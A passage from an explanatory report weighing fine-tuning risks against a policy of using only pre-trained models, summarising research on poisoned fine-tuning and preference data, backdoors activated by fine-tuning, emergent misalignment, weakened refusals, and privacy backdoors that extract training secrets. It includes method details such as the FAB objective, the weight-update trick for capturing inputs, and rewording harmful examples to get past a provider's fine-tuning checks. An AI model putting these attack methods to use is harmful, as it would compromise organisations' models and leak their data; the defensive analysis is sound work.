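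Commercial models were also vulnerable. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the highest possible score for political bias, although most of OpenAI's models did not learn the insecure-code backdoor. OpenAI's checks blocked some of the fine-tuned models, but Bowen and colleagues got past them by rewording the harmful examples. After fine-tuning on the reworded examples, GPT-4o refused 4% of harmful test requests, down from 94%.

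### Poisoned preferences

Some fine-tuning data consist of preferences instead of answers to imitate. Each example contains a prompt and two replies, with a label for the better one. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) explains the two common ways to use such data. A developer can train a separate reward model to predict the labels and then train the language model to score well with it, or train the language model directly on the pairs. Either way, someone who can change the labels can reward bad behaviour.

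*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) tested the method with a reward model. The poisoned labels favoured harmful replies when the prompt contained a trigger, to create a backdoor that would make the model comply with any harmful request, including on new topics. The backdoor appeared once 5% of the data was poisoned, in models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. An attacker may need less if they choose the pairs well, since *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) reports that poisoning the most influential pairs took a fraction of the data that random poisoning required.

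In October 2026, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* described a test that trained a Qwen model directly on pairs of replies, with 10% of the pairs poisoned. The model assigned a higher probability to the attacker's preferred reply than to the other reply in 1.3% of the poisoned pairs before training and in 99.6% afterwards. However, the attack had only limited success when the model wrote its own replies to new prompts.

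The likely reason is that this method teaches the model to rank two replies. Suppose training raises the probability of a harmful reply from 0.0001 to 0.002 and lowers that of the harmless one to 0.001. The model is now more likely to write the harmful reply than the harmless one, but it will still almost always write something else. The Qwen model's helpfulness score rose by 18.3 percentage points, as expected with 90% of the pairs clean, but this increase would encourage a developer to keep the dataset.

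### How the numbers compare with pre-training

For agents, the fine-tuning attacks used far fewer poisoned examples than the most effective pre-training attack.

| Experiment | Stage | Poisoned examples | Poison rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, shop agent | Fine-tuning | 100 | 2.5% | 97% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web agent | Fine-tuning | 454 | 1% | 99% |
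| Syros and colleagues, unfamiliar projects | Fine-tuning | About 600 | 25% | 33–63% |
| Syros and colleagues, unfamiliar projects | Fine-tuning | About 1,200 | 50% | 84–95% |
| Hu and colleagues, company path, 4 billion weights | Pre-training | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 51% per attempt |

The pre-training attack used between 400 and 5,000 times as many examples. This probably overstates the difference in how many an attacker needs, because Hu and colleagues did not look for the smallest number of examples that would work with the company path. Syros and colleagues also warn against comparing the poison rates directly, since a short web document and a long coding session are different units.

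For simple behaviour, the numbers are much closer. Making a model write gibberish took 250 documents in pre-training, which is within the range of the fine-tuning attacks. The larger difference is in access. If 0.13% of attempted web comments reach the corpus, as Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try about 77,000 pages to get 100 comments in, while a contributor to a fine-tuning dataset could submit 100 examples in a single file.

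### What if the organisation wrote and checked the data itself?

Many organisations would object that they don't train on strangers' data. The objection is sound if employees write both the questions and the answers from internal documents. An outsider then has no obvious way to poison the data, and the main risk is a malicious employee or an intruder. A set of a few thousand examples is also small enough for people to check.

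Even a partial check can help. If a set contains 4,000 clean sessions and 100 poisoned ones, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one poisoned session, but still has to recognise it. In the shop attack, a simple program could reveal the poisoned sessions by listing every outside address the agent sends data to. The organisation knows which addresses belong on that list, information that a general-purpose guardrail model lacks.

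Such a list would not expose poison that changes the model's judgement. Suppose an attacker sends the insurer 100 small but valid claims that all contain the word "marigold". The insurer rightly pays them and later trains its model on past decisions. Every example is correct, so a reviewer has no reason to remove any, but the model may learn to associate the word with approval. Bowen and colleagues call this kind of attack clean-label poisoning. It might fail here, because the model can predict approval from the details that make the claims valid, without relying on the word.

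Bowen and colleagues designed their political-bias test to represent a company that wants balanced news articles but accidentally collects too many from one side, with no attacker involved. The test used as few as 25 to 100 slanted examples. It was harsher than most real cases, because the slanted answers were extreme and the rest of the data came from books, with no opposing articles to balance the slant.

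Past customer messages are riskier than internal documents, but the risk depends largely on who wrote the replies. A customer can put a trigger in a message, but an employee who answers it properly will not supply the malicious response the model would have to learn. If an AI agent wrote the reply, the customer may have controlled both sides of the example, because hidden instructions in the message can change what the agent does. User ratings also let outsiders control the label, though usually not the reply being rated.

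Recorded agent sessions are the hardest fine-tuning data to vouch for. The organisation may own the agent, the computer and the logs, but other people wrote the pages and tool outputs that the agent read. Keeping only successful sessions does not remove the poison, because the agents in the shop attack leaked the data and still completed the customer's request. A reviewer would have to check every action against the customer's request, including actions left out of the final reply.

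## Can fine-tuning on clean data make a model less safe?

An organisation that writes and checks every fine-tuning example can still end up with a less safe model. Fine-tuning often weakens the refusals that the supplier taught the model, even without an attack. If someone has tampered with the base model, clean fine-tuning can also activate a hidden behaviour or store private examples where an attacker can later retrieve them.

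### Harmless data can weaken refusals

In 2023, Qi, Henderson and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning. They describe the results in Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples made both models comply with most harmful requests, including kinds the examples did not cover. For GPT-3.5, this cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning on 10 to 100 examples that only encouraged obedience to the user also removed the safeguards, and moderation tools did not flag these examples.

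The researchers then trained on popular, harmless datasets, and compliance with harmful requests rose again, though by less. This is the result that matters to an organisation with clean data. Later work shows that the effect depends heavily on the kind of data.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the effects of fine-tuning seven chat models on different harmless datasets, with three training runs for each pairing of model and dataset. Adapters trained on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 runs and raised compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 percentage points. Dolly, a similar collection, weakened refusals in 18 of 21 runs, and Code-Alpaca, a set of coding instructions, did so in 15. Datasets for one narrow task mostly changed compliance by a few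 points. One exception was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, which raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B.

Updating all the weights made models less safe than training an adapter did, and the fully fine-tuned models complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests. Runs with the same model and data also differed by chance, by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so one run that produces a safe model does not guarantee that the next will.

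Fine-tuning on narrow tasks is not reliably safe either. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that adapters trained on GSM8K substantially reduced safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The content of individual examples may explain some of these differences. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), earlier researchers weakened a model's safety by fine-tuning it on harmless examples selected because they resemble harmful ones in the model's internal representations.

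The fine-tuned models apparently still recognise harmful requests. According to the title of the seven-model study, a simple linear test on a model's internal activity can still detect harmfulness after refusals have weakened. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) locates the damage in a mechanism near the model's output that produces refusals. This would explain both why the models still recognise harmful requests and why their safety can be recovered.

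This is the most likely danger in fine-tuning, because it needs neither an attacker nor a mistake in the data. How much it matters depends on the product. The insurer's claims model rarely gets harmful requests, whereas a public chatbot gets many. An organisation can measure the damage by giving the model the same harmful requests before and after each training run. The method in *RefusalGuard* preserved much more of the models' safety during maths training, but Qi, Henderson and colleagues warned in 2024 that no existing protection was guaranteed to work.

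### Narrow training on bad examples can change behaviour broadly

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money. They called this emergent misalignment and published the work in *Nature* in January 2026.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models of up to 671 billion weights. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, which separates the effect of the security flaws from the effect of fine-tuning in general. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two of the open models became misaligned in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion weights.

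Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested smaller models, with 4 billion to 70 billion weights, on a wider range of bad data. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. If a model misbehaved at rate *r* before training and *r*′ afterwards, its score was

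(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

For example, a model whose rate of misbehavior rises from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, because the rate has risen by half of the 80 percentage points possible. The average score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, but only 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, the two newest models.

New models may not be immune. Gemma-4-31B still scored 0.425 for deception. In Qwen3.8-27B, the adapter could not change an important component in 48 of the 64 layers, which may have limited its effect. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, since it also did worse on ordinary benchmarks.

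Model size did not predict the scores in this experiment, which seems to contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, but the choice of data may explain the difference. After training on insecure code, these smaller models gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions that researchers usually ask, though they became more discriminatory, with an average discrimination score of 0.18. After training on incorrect financial advice, they gave misaligned answers to the eight questions about 18% of the time. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that the effect depends on seemingly minor properties of the training data.

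The most relevant result for an organisation with good data is that the control models, which Domingues and colleagues trained on the same prompts with good answers, kept scores near zero. Emergent misalignment is therefore mainly a danger of bad data, though the data need not come from an attacker. A company could cause it by training a coding assistant on its own old, insecure programs. However, researchers have also produced the effect with examples that look innocent individually, such as unusual aesthetic preferences.

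Shorter training helps prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that, in the runs where open models became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task before the misalignment appeared. A company that doesn't know its data are faulty wouldn't think to look for the point where misalignment appears, but it could still stop training once performance on the task levels off.

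### Traits can pass through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also became fond of owls, although the lists contained nothing about them. Misalignment could pass from one model to another in the same way.

This matters to organisations that fine-tune on another model's answers, because a reviewer who reads every example would find nothing to remove. But the effect did not appear when the two models came from different base models, so it is a risk mainly when an organisation fine-tunes one copy of a model on another copy's answers. An organisation can avoid the problem by using examples written by employees or by a model it has good reason to trust.

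### Backdoors that fine-tuning activates

Kurita and colleagues designed backdoors to survive the user's fine-tuning. An attacker can also make the fine-tuning itself the trigger. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, built models that behave normally as released and misbehave after a user trains them on clean data. The attacker needs no access to that data and does nothing after publishing the model.

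Their method, called FAB, adjusts the weights θ to minimise

λ₁ · *D*(θ) + λ₂ · *L*(ft(θ)) + λ₃ · *L*(θ + ε).

*D* measures how much the model's answers differ from those of a normal model, so the first term makes the released model look normal. *L* is low when a model shows the behaviour the attacker wants. For the second term, the attacker repeatedly simulates a user's fine-tuning, ft, with 50 short training steps on general instructions and checks how the resulting model behaves. The last term adds random noise ε to the weights so that many kinds of change, not just the simulated fine-tuning, will activate the behaviour. The λs set the relative importance of the terms.

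In one test, a tampered version of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, had a hidden behaviour of mentioning a fast-food brand. It did so in 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless data raised the rate to 47.2% with code, 65.3% with maths and 43.8% with medical questions. With general instructions, the rate was only 0.6%, probably because those examples directly trained the model to answer normally.

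Another version stopped refusing harmful requests. The table compares how often a tampered Llama model with 3 billion weights and an untampered copy complied with such requests.

| Fine-tuning data | Untampered model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| Code | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| Maths | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Medical questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |

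The tampered copy would have scored better than the untampered model in a safety test of the models as released. Fine-tuning also made the untampered model less safe, even when the data was mathematical or medical, perhaps because these runs updated all the weights.

Tests by Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that the attack is fragile, although they call it robust to the user's choices. They varied the training settings for a Llama model that had 1 billion weights and contained the hidden advertisement. With the standard settings and medical data, the brand appeared in 43.6% of answers. Training an adapter instead of all the weights reduced this to 8.8%, and doubling the learning rate (the size of each training step) reduced it to 0.6%. Many organisations train adapters, so this attack would often fail against them. An attacker who publishes a popular model may not mind, because the attack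 has to work on only some users.

The method also takes far more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, so the researchers tried it only on models of up to 3 billion weights. The tampered models lost some ability. The Llama model in the table scored 56.4% on school maths, compared with 68.5% for the original. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes the limits of the attack as unclear. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes similar backdoors for image models.

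This makes a dormant backdoor less likely in practice than an ordinary loss of refusals. A dormant backdoor is also easier to find than one with a secret trigger, because the behaviour appears in normal use after fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues saw the behaviour within a few hundred training steps. They recommend testing the fine-tuned model instead of relying on tests of the base model, and suggest that adding noise to the weights or compressing them could expose the behaviour before fine-tuning.

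### Weights that store private examples

A tampered base model can also help an attacker steal the data that an organisation uses for fine-tuning. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed how a few altered weights can capture a training example. The simplest version uses one unit of the network, which takes an input *x* and computes

*h* = max(0, *w* · *x* + *b*).

The attacker chooses *w* and *b* so that *h* is zero for nearly every input. When a rare input makes it positive, training adjusts the unit. If *g* is the gradient of the error with respect to *h* and η is the learning rate, the new values are

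*w*′ = *w* − η*gx* and *b*′ = *b* − η*g*.

The attacker knows the original *w* and *b*. If they also have the fine-tuned weights, they can recover the private input *x* by dividing the change in *w* by the change in *b*.

Later training would normally alter this record. Feng and Tramèr designed the unit so that the first adjustment is usually large enough to push *w* · *x* + *b* below zero for all later inputs. The unit then stops responding, so its weights keep the captured example until training ends.

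The researchers recovered dozens of training examples from image classifiers and from BERT, an older language model, which they fine-tuned to sort questions by type. Some of the recovered sentences were nearly perfect copies. But the attack required a copy of the fine-tuned weights, which most companies keep private. Recovering examples through queries alone worked only on much simpler networks. They did not test chat models or adapters.

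*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to chat models that an attacker can only query. The attacker is the supplier, who trains the model to respond to a special instruction by copying out a user query from its training data. The instruction specifies the query's first word. After a customer fine-tunes the model, the same instruction produces queries from the customer's data.

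The researchers tested four Qwen and Llama models, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. They recovered up to 76.3% of the queries word for word without knowing how any of them began, and up to 94.9% when they knew all the opening words. The backdoor did not lower the models' scores on general benchmarks. Training for longer made the queries easier to steal, because the models memorised the data better.

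In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) ran the same attack on four models with mathematics and coding data and got much weaker results. The attack recovered between 0.2% and 4.5% of the queries almost word for word. In four of the eight combinations of model and dataset, it recovered less than they could extract from a model with no backdoor. The two studies used different datasets and numbers of attempts, so it is hard to tell which result is more typical. The 76.3% figure is best read as what can happen under favourable conditions.

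Furukawa and Oprea also found that fine-tuning leaks some data without any attack. After they fine-tuned an untampered model on clean data, they could extract 1.2% to 2.4% of the queries, up from at most 0.5% before. Their attack, in which an outsider contributes poisoned examples, raised this to as much as 8.4%.

Organisations can make this theft harder by training the model to predict only the answers, not the users' queries. This makes the model less likely to memorise the queries, and Furukawa and Oprea found that it reduced leaks in their own attack. The attack by Zhang, Sun and colleagues depends on training the model to predict both, which is the default in several popular tools. Restricting access also helps, because the thief must be able to query the finished model, often many times. Zhang, Sun and colleagues generated 2,000 answers for each opening word, or up to 100,000 for 50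 words. A model that only a few employees can use is therefore a poor target, and the operator of a public model could notice or limit such traffic.

### Model code that steals secrets during training

In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) hid a data-stealing program in the custom code that some models need to load. The attack works even if an organisation fine-tunes the model on a computer with no internet connection, because the stolen data leak later through the deployed model's answers.

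During fine-tuning, the program looks for text that looks like passwords, access keys, phone numbers and similar secrets. It gives each one a number and trains the model, alongside its normal task, to return the secret when someone asks for that number. It also adds a check code so the attacker can tell a real secret from one the model invented. The extra training does not appear directly in the error figure that engineers watch. Once the model is public, the attacker requests the secrets by number, one after another.

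The researchers planted between about 170 and 850 artificial secrets in three datasets and fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights. They recovered more than 98% of the secrets exactly, while performance on the normal task fell by at most 3%. The attack by Zhang, Sun and colleagues recovered none, because a random key has no natural opening word to search for. However, the researchers' method has a limited capacity. In a test with the medical dataset, its success rate fell to about 67% when secrets made up 0.68% of the text, and to 17% at 0.82%.

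Four security scanners raised no alerts about the malicious files. Li, Zhou and colleagues also had AI models review the code 30 times, and none of the reviews identified the theft. But the researchers asked for a general safety review and did not mention backdoors. In the one review they printed in detail, the model rated the unusual handling of gradients as a high risk to data integrity. A person who followed up that warning might have found the attack.

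Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single example, stopped the theft completely. It also removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and malicious model code could switch it off. Refusing custom code is simpler, but the researchers found that nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face required it. Removing passwords and keys from the data before training helps regardless of what code the model uses.

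Of the attacks that use a tampered base model, this one is closest to what criminals already do, because it relies on custom code, as did the fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency. But if the computer is online, custom code can send secrets out immediately, so an attacker would need this more complicated method only against an organisation that trains offline.

### Only organisations that fine-tune suffer the damage

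Dormant backdoors and data-stealing attacks both require a compromised base model, but neither does its intended damage until someone fine-tunes that model. The tampered Phi-2 almost never mentioned the brand before fine-tuning. A data-stealing model cannot reveal an organisation's private examples if it has never trained on them.

Avoiding fine-tuning doesn't make a compromised model safe to use. Its supplier may have added an ordinary backdoor as well, and malicious code can attack the computer as soon as the model loads. A tampered model can also leak private data without being fine-tuned on it. *RAGLeak* (2026) describes a backdoor that leaks documents supplied through retrieval.

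The dormant backdoors and the thefts are all laboratory demonstrations, and each depends on the victim choosing a model from a malicious or compromised source. Furukawa and Oprea point out that an organisation can reduce this risk by getting its base model directly from a trusted supplier. This doesn't prevent the loss of refusals, which can happen when a sound model from an honest supplier is fine-tuned.

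## What does a pre-trained-only policy forbid, and which risks does it remove?

A pre-trained-only policy forbids any training after a model's release. This removes the risks that come from an organisation's own training, such as poisoned fine-tuning data and the loss of refusals. The supplier's model may still be poisoned, so the policy also needs rules about where models come from. "Pre-trained-only" is a descriptive label, not a term from a standard. The closest advice, from OWASP, refers to a "ready-made model".

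### Rules an organisation could adopt

The policy fits into six rules:

1. Staff use only models on an approved list. They download each one from its original supplier, in a data-only format and without custom code, or use it through an approved host.
2. The list names an exact version of each model, and a new version needs a new approval.
3. Nobody fine-tunes a model, whether by changing its weights or by training an adapter.
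4. Nobody uses adapters, merged models or fine-tuned copies from third parties.
5. Suppliers may not train on the organisation's prompts, documents or ratings.
6. An exception needs written approval, a named owner and an end date.

The exact version means a file with a known hash for a downloaded model, or a dated version for a hosted model, if the supplier offers one. In its supply-chain guidance, OWASP warns about silent model updates and recommends recording which external model each version of a system used. In its 2025 entry on supply-chain risks, OWASP also advises relying on a maintained version of the model, which can conflict with pinning because an old version may stop receiving fixes. An organisation that pins versions therefore needs a date for reviewing each one.

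The ban on fine-tuning should cover the training services that suppliers sell. If a supplier trains a private version of its model on the customer's examples, poisoned examples do the same damage as they would if the customer trained the model itself. But a specialised model that the supplier offers to everyone, such as one for medical questions, counts as a released model, and the supplier is responsible for the specialised data.

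Some methods involve training even though they don't change the weights. A soft prompt, for example, is a list of numbers computed from training examples and placed before the user's text. The policy should forbid soft prompts because poisoned examples can corrupt them and nobody can read them. It can allow software that searches for better wording for ordinary instructions, because a person can read the result.

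The policy also needs a rule for compression, because compressing a model involves no training but rounding its weights can activate a hidden backdoor. The simplest rule is to use a compressed version from the original supplier. An organisation that compresses a model itself should test the compressed copy as well as the original.

Good benchmark scores are a poor reason for an exception to the ban on third-party models. OWASP notes that merged models have topped a public leaderboard and that attackers can train a model to pass published tests. In one of its scenarios, which is relevant to the insurer with the "marigold" problem, an attacker fine-tunes a popular model to do well in insurance, removes key safety features and adds narrow triggers. Victims then adopt the model because of its scores.

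The rule about suppliers' training mostly protects confidentiality. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* advises asking whether a host trains on customers' input, though in the vast majority of cases it does not. One of OWASP's scenarios is that a supplier can change its terms so that customers have to opt out. A contract therefore gives better protection than an account setting. Neither does much against poisoning, because the supplier may still learn from other customers' ratings.

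An organisation should also apply the rules to every language model in a product, not only the chat model. OWASP gives the example of a product that combines a hosted general-purpose model, a classifier on the organisation's own machines and a fine-tuned embedding model. An embedding model turns text into numbers so that a search program can find passages with similar meanings. If someone poisoned the embedding model's training data, the search program could rank an attacker's documents above the right ones.

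### What the organisation can still do

Staff can still change what the model does by changing its input. The insurer could write instructions that explain when to pay a claim and include several example letters with the correct decisions. It could use retrieval to add the customer's insurance contract to each request. It could also give the model a tool that checks whether a claim number exists.

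These methods have a security advantage over fine-tuning because people can read the instructions, examples and documents, and deleting a bad one ends its effect on later requests. If an attacker's valid "marigold" claims ended up among the example letters, the insurer could stop them from affecting later requests by removing them from the prompt.

The model's input still needs protection. OWASP recommends protecting a document store used for retrieval with the same security measures as training data. Instructions also need version control and restricted access. An organisation that replaces fine-tuning with retrieval may have more documents to protect than it had training examples.

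### What official guidance recommends

OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a security guide that helped shape the international AI security standard ISO/IEC 27090, contains the nearest thing to an official version of the policy. Its overview separates three arrangements, each of which adds duties to the one before. An organisation that uses a model run by a supplier has to secure its own application, prompts, documents and tool permissions. If it runs a model that someone else made, it must also check the model's files and protect the machines. If it trains or adapts a model itself, it is also responsible for the training data, the training process and the finished weights.

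OWASP says that organisations can prefer a ready-made model "if possible, and depending on price". It cites the cost, expertise and amount of data that training requires. Avoiding poisoned data is a consequence of this advice but not its stated purpose, and OWASP does not recommend a ban.

The main duty of an organisation that uses a ready-made model is to choose and check the supplier. This is hard because, as OWASP acknowledges, suppliers usually reveal little about their defences against poisoning. If a supplier will not explain how it handles a risk, the customer can, according to OWASP, accept the risk, add its own protection or choose another supplier. A contract can set out who pays if something goes wrong, but the customer cannot tell from it whether the weights contain a backdoor.

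Under OWASP's threat-modelling questions, an organisation should consider a poisoned model if the supplier trains or fine-tunes it, and poisoned data and tampering in its own development environment if the organisation does so itself. An organisation that fine-tunes someone else's model has to consider both. If it stops fine-tuning, the danger from its own data disappears and the danger from the supplier stays the same, although OWASP's questions could give the impression that it exchanges one danger for the other.

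OWASP's other advice is less favourable to the policy. Its 2025 entry on data and model poisoning (LLM04) recommends fine-tuning on specific datasets to adapt models to different uses. OWASP gives greater accuracy as the reason, which is odd in a list of defences against poisoning. The same list recommends storing user-supplied information in a searchable database, so that the organisation can change it without retraining the model. An organisation could therefore cite the list in support of either fine-tuning or retrieval.

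OWASP published a new edition of its risk list in August 2026. The poisoning entry is now LLM05 and also covers "fine-tuning subversion", according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The entry therefore counts fine-tuning as a point of attack, which is compatible with either banning it or checking the data better.

OWASP considers the supplier controls in ISO 27002, a general information security standard, sufficient for most of the work of checking suppliers, but finds no controls there for the provenance of data. For that, OWASP points to a report on AI data supply chains from ETSI, a European standards body. An organisation that already follows ISO 27002 would therefore also need to ask where a model's training data came from and who had access to it.

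### How Lawrence Livermore vets a model

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory, has its own procedure for staff who want to download a language model. They first record the model's purpose, where it will run, who will use it, what data it will receive and which tools it will access. Then they identify the exact version, the download source and the weight files, with checksums if available.

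A model's country of origin matters for legal reasons, but it is weak evidence of whether a particular file contains a backdoor. The Department of Energy bans DeepSeek's products, including its open weights, from its equipment and from any device that can reach its network. Staff must also consider whether a permitted model was trained on the output of a banned one.

LLNL treats a model download like a software installation. It rates safetensors files as low risk if the user doesn't allow extra code or templates, and PyTorch's pickle-based files as high risk. It says staff should inspect the additional content of GGUF files and run the model in a closed environment that blocks outbound internet access and can reach only the data and networks the model needs.

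These checks would have helped against the attacks found on Hugging Face. The fake Qwen2 models needed permission to run custom code, which the laboratory treats as a high risk. Carefully inspecting the GGUF files could have revealed the malicious chat templates. Blocking internet access would hinder a model designed to steal secrets, as long as the block includes the name lookups that JFrog's researchers used.

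None of the steps tests how the model behaves. A backdoored model with safe files, a clear licence and a well-known maker could pass them all. OWASP suggests running models from less trusted sources in isolation and watching for unusual use of the network or computer. That could expose an attack that starts immediately, but probably not one that starts only when a secret trigger appears.

LLNL does not forbid fine-tuning but asks whether the model's licence permits it, so an organisation that wanted a pre-trained-only policy would have to add the ban. The procedure is a useful example of how to handle exceptions, because at almost every step LLNL tells staff to stop and ask a security officer if they are unsure.

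### What happens to each entry point

The table compares an organisation that follows all six rules with one that downloads models freely and fine-tunes them.

| Entry point | Effect of the policy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, ratings and recorded sessions used for the organisation's fine-tuning | Removed | The organisation trains on none of them |
| Loss of refusals through clean fine-tuning | Removed | The supplier's safety training stays as released |
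| Backdoors that fine-tuning activates | Removed | Nobody carries out the fine-tuning that would activate them |
| Theft of private fine-tuning examples through the model | Removed | The organisation's examples never enter the weights |
| Malicious training software | Removed | The organisation has no training process to attack |
| Third parties' adapters, merges and fine-tuned models | Removed, if staff obey | The rules forbid them |
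| Fake or altered copies on a model hub | Reduced | Staff check the source and the hash |
| Malicious code in model files | Reduced | Staff reject custom code and unsafe formats, but software can have flaws |
| Backdoors that compression activates | Reduced | Staff use the supplier's compressed version or test their own |
| Unannounced changes to a hosted model | Reduced | The organisation fixes the version where the host allows it |
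| Data for a specialised task | Moved to the supplier | The organisation buys a specialised model instead of training one |
| The supplier's pre-training and post-training data | Unchanged | The organisation uses whatever the supplier trained |
| A malicious employee or intruder at the supplier | Unchanged | The official file would contain the altered weights |
| Documents, instructions and tool outputs | Unchanged, or larger | The organisation may rely on them more |
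| The copy of the model in use | Unchanged | An intruder can still replace the weights or change the settings |

The ban on fine-tuning produces the first five results. Researchers have demonstrated the first four of these risks in experiments, and OWASP reports a real attack in which model developers downloaded malicious software in a compromised component of PyTorch. The rules about sources and file formats protect against the attacks that criminals have already carried out on model hubs, and an organisation could adopt those rules without banning fine-tuning.

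An organisation that does not fine-tune models avoids the risk of malicious training software. OWASP notes that some AI software runs during development and can access the training data and the weights. The organisation also does not have to send training data to the host of a model, or collect its most sensitive examples in one place for training. It still has to protect any copies it keeps for retrieval or testing.

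The policy's effect on third-party models depends on whether staff follow the rules. Many AI services are free, and OWASP observes that employees are tempted to use them when they have no good alternative. It recommends providing an approved model that is good enough. If the policy makes the approved model much worse at a task, some employees may turn to a service that nobody has checked.

### What the policy costs in capability

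How much a team loses by not fine-tuning depends on whether the model lacks information or skill. If it doesn't know the insurer's current prices, retrieval can supply them and is easier to keep up to date than weights. OWASP calls retrieval an attractive alternative to fine-tuning, which it considers expensive and difficult, and says retrieval may be enough. Retrieval helps less when the model has the right information but handles it badly, for example by choosing the wrong action on a website.

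Fine-tuning can greatly improve a small model that lacks a skill. Boisvert and colleagues trained a small web agent on a stronger model's recorded sessions, and it went from completing almost none of its ordinary tasks to completing about one in six. Better instructions alone would probably not close a gap that large. But an organisation under the policy could use the stronger model directly, so it might pay more for each task but lose little ability.

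Additional training does not always improve a model that its supplier has already trained heavily. In the coding experiments by Syros and colleagues, only the smaller model scored higher after fine-tuning than before, and only on one of the two benchmarks. These models were fine-tuned on poisoned examples, so clean fine-tuning might have done better. The results are still a reason to measure the benefit of fine-tuning before assuming that the policy greatly reduces performance.

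Examples in the prompt can teach a format or a way of making decisions, but the model has to process them again with every request. Suppose the insurer includes 20 example letters of 500 tokens each and handles 100,000 claims a month. The examples add

20 × 500 × 100,000 = 1 billion tokens a month.

Suppliers often reduce the cost of a long prompt by charging less for text that repeats at the start of every request. Fine-tuning would move that cost into a single training run, after which the model could answer with a much shorter prompt. For a busy service with a narrow task, this may be the strongest practical argument against the policy.

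The policy can also create a security problem. A small model on the organisation's own computers keeps private data in-house, but it may need fine-tuning to be good enough to use. Without fine-tuning, the organisation may choose a larger hosted model, which must receive the data in readable form. OWASP describes a similar dilemma, in which sensitive data is safest in an organisation's own smaller model, but that model typically performs worse. For example, a hospital that banned fine-tuning to avoid poisoned data might send patients' records to another company instead.

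The policy also makes a poisoned model harder to repair. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* explains that users cannot patch a poisoned model like ordinary software, and that the remedies are to recheck the data, retrain the model or replace it. An organisation that never trains models can only replace the model or wait for its supplier to act. It would recover faster if it had already tested a model from another supplier.

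#### Measuring the loss before granting an exception

An organisation can estimate how much performance it would give up under this policy by comparing two systems on its own task. One is the released model with carefully written instructions, examples and retrieval. The other is a version fine-tuned in an isolated environment on data that staff have checked. Giving the released model only a one-line instruction would exaggerate the benefit of fine-tuning.

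The test also needs enough cases. Suppose each system is right about 90% of the time and the insurer tests each on a separate set of 500 letters. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points.

A fine-tuned model that scores 2 points higher may therefore have done so by chance. The comparison is usually more precise if the insurer gives both systems the same letters and looks at the ones on which they disagree. It should also compare running costs, because the two systems may be equally accurate but need prompts of very different lengths.

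### Fine-tuning only on vetted data

A milder policy would keep the rules about suppliers, versions and third-party models but allow fine-tuning if the organisation can account for every training example.

OWASP describes several suitable controls. Staff can record where each example came from and store hashes to detect later changes. They can keep the training environment separate from the rest of the development system and limit access to it. Software can search for unusual examples, remove the most suspicious ones and send borderline cases to a person. If staff keep earlier versions of the dataset, they can trace a problem and return to a clean copy.

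Such controls work less well on recorded agent sessions than on examples that employees wrote themselves. Guardrail models missed nearly all the directly poisoned sessions in tests by Boisvert and colleagues. Human reviewers may do better, but reading 4,000 sessions at five minutes each would take one person about 333 hours, or about eight working weeks.

OWASP also recommends adding clean examples to outnumber the poisoned ones, but the results of Souly and colleagues suggest that this gives little protection against a backdoor.

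Vetting addresses only the training examples, so fine-tuning on clean data still carries other risks, such as weaker refusals and leaks of private data. An organisation that allows fine-tuning on vetted data therefore has to retest the model after each training run and control who can query it. A complete ban on fine-tuning avoids that work and the need to vet training data.

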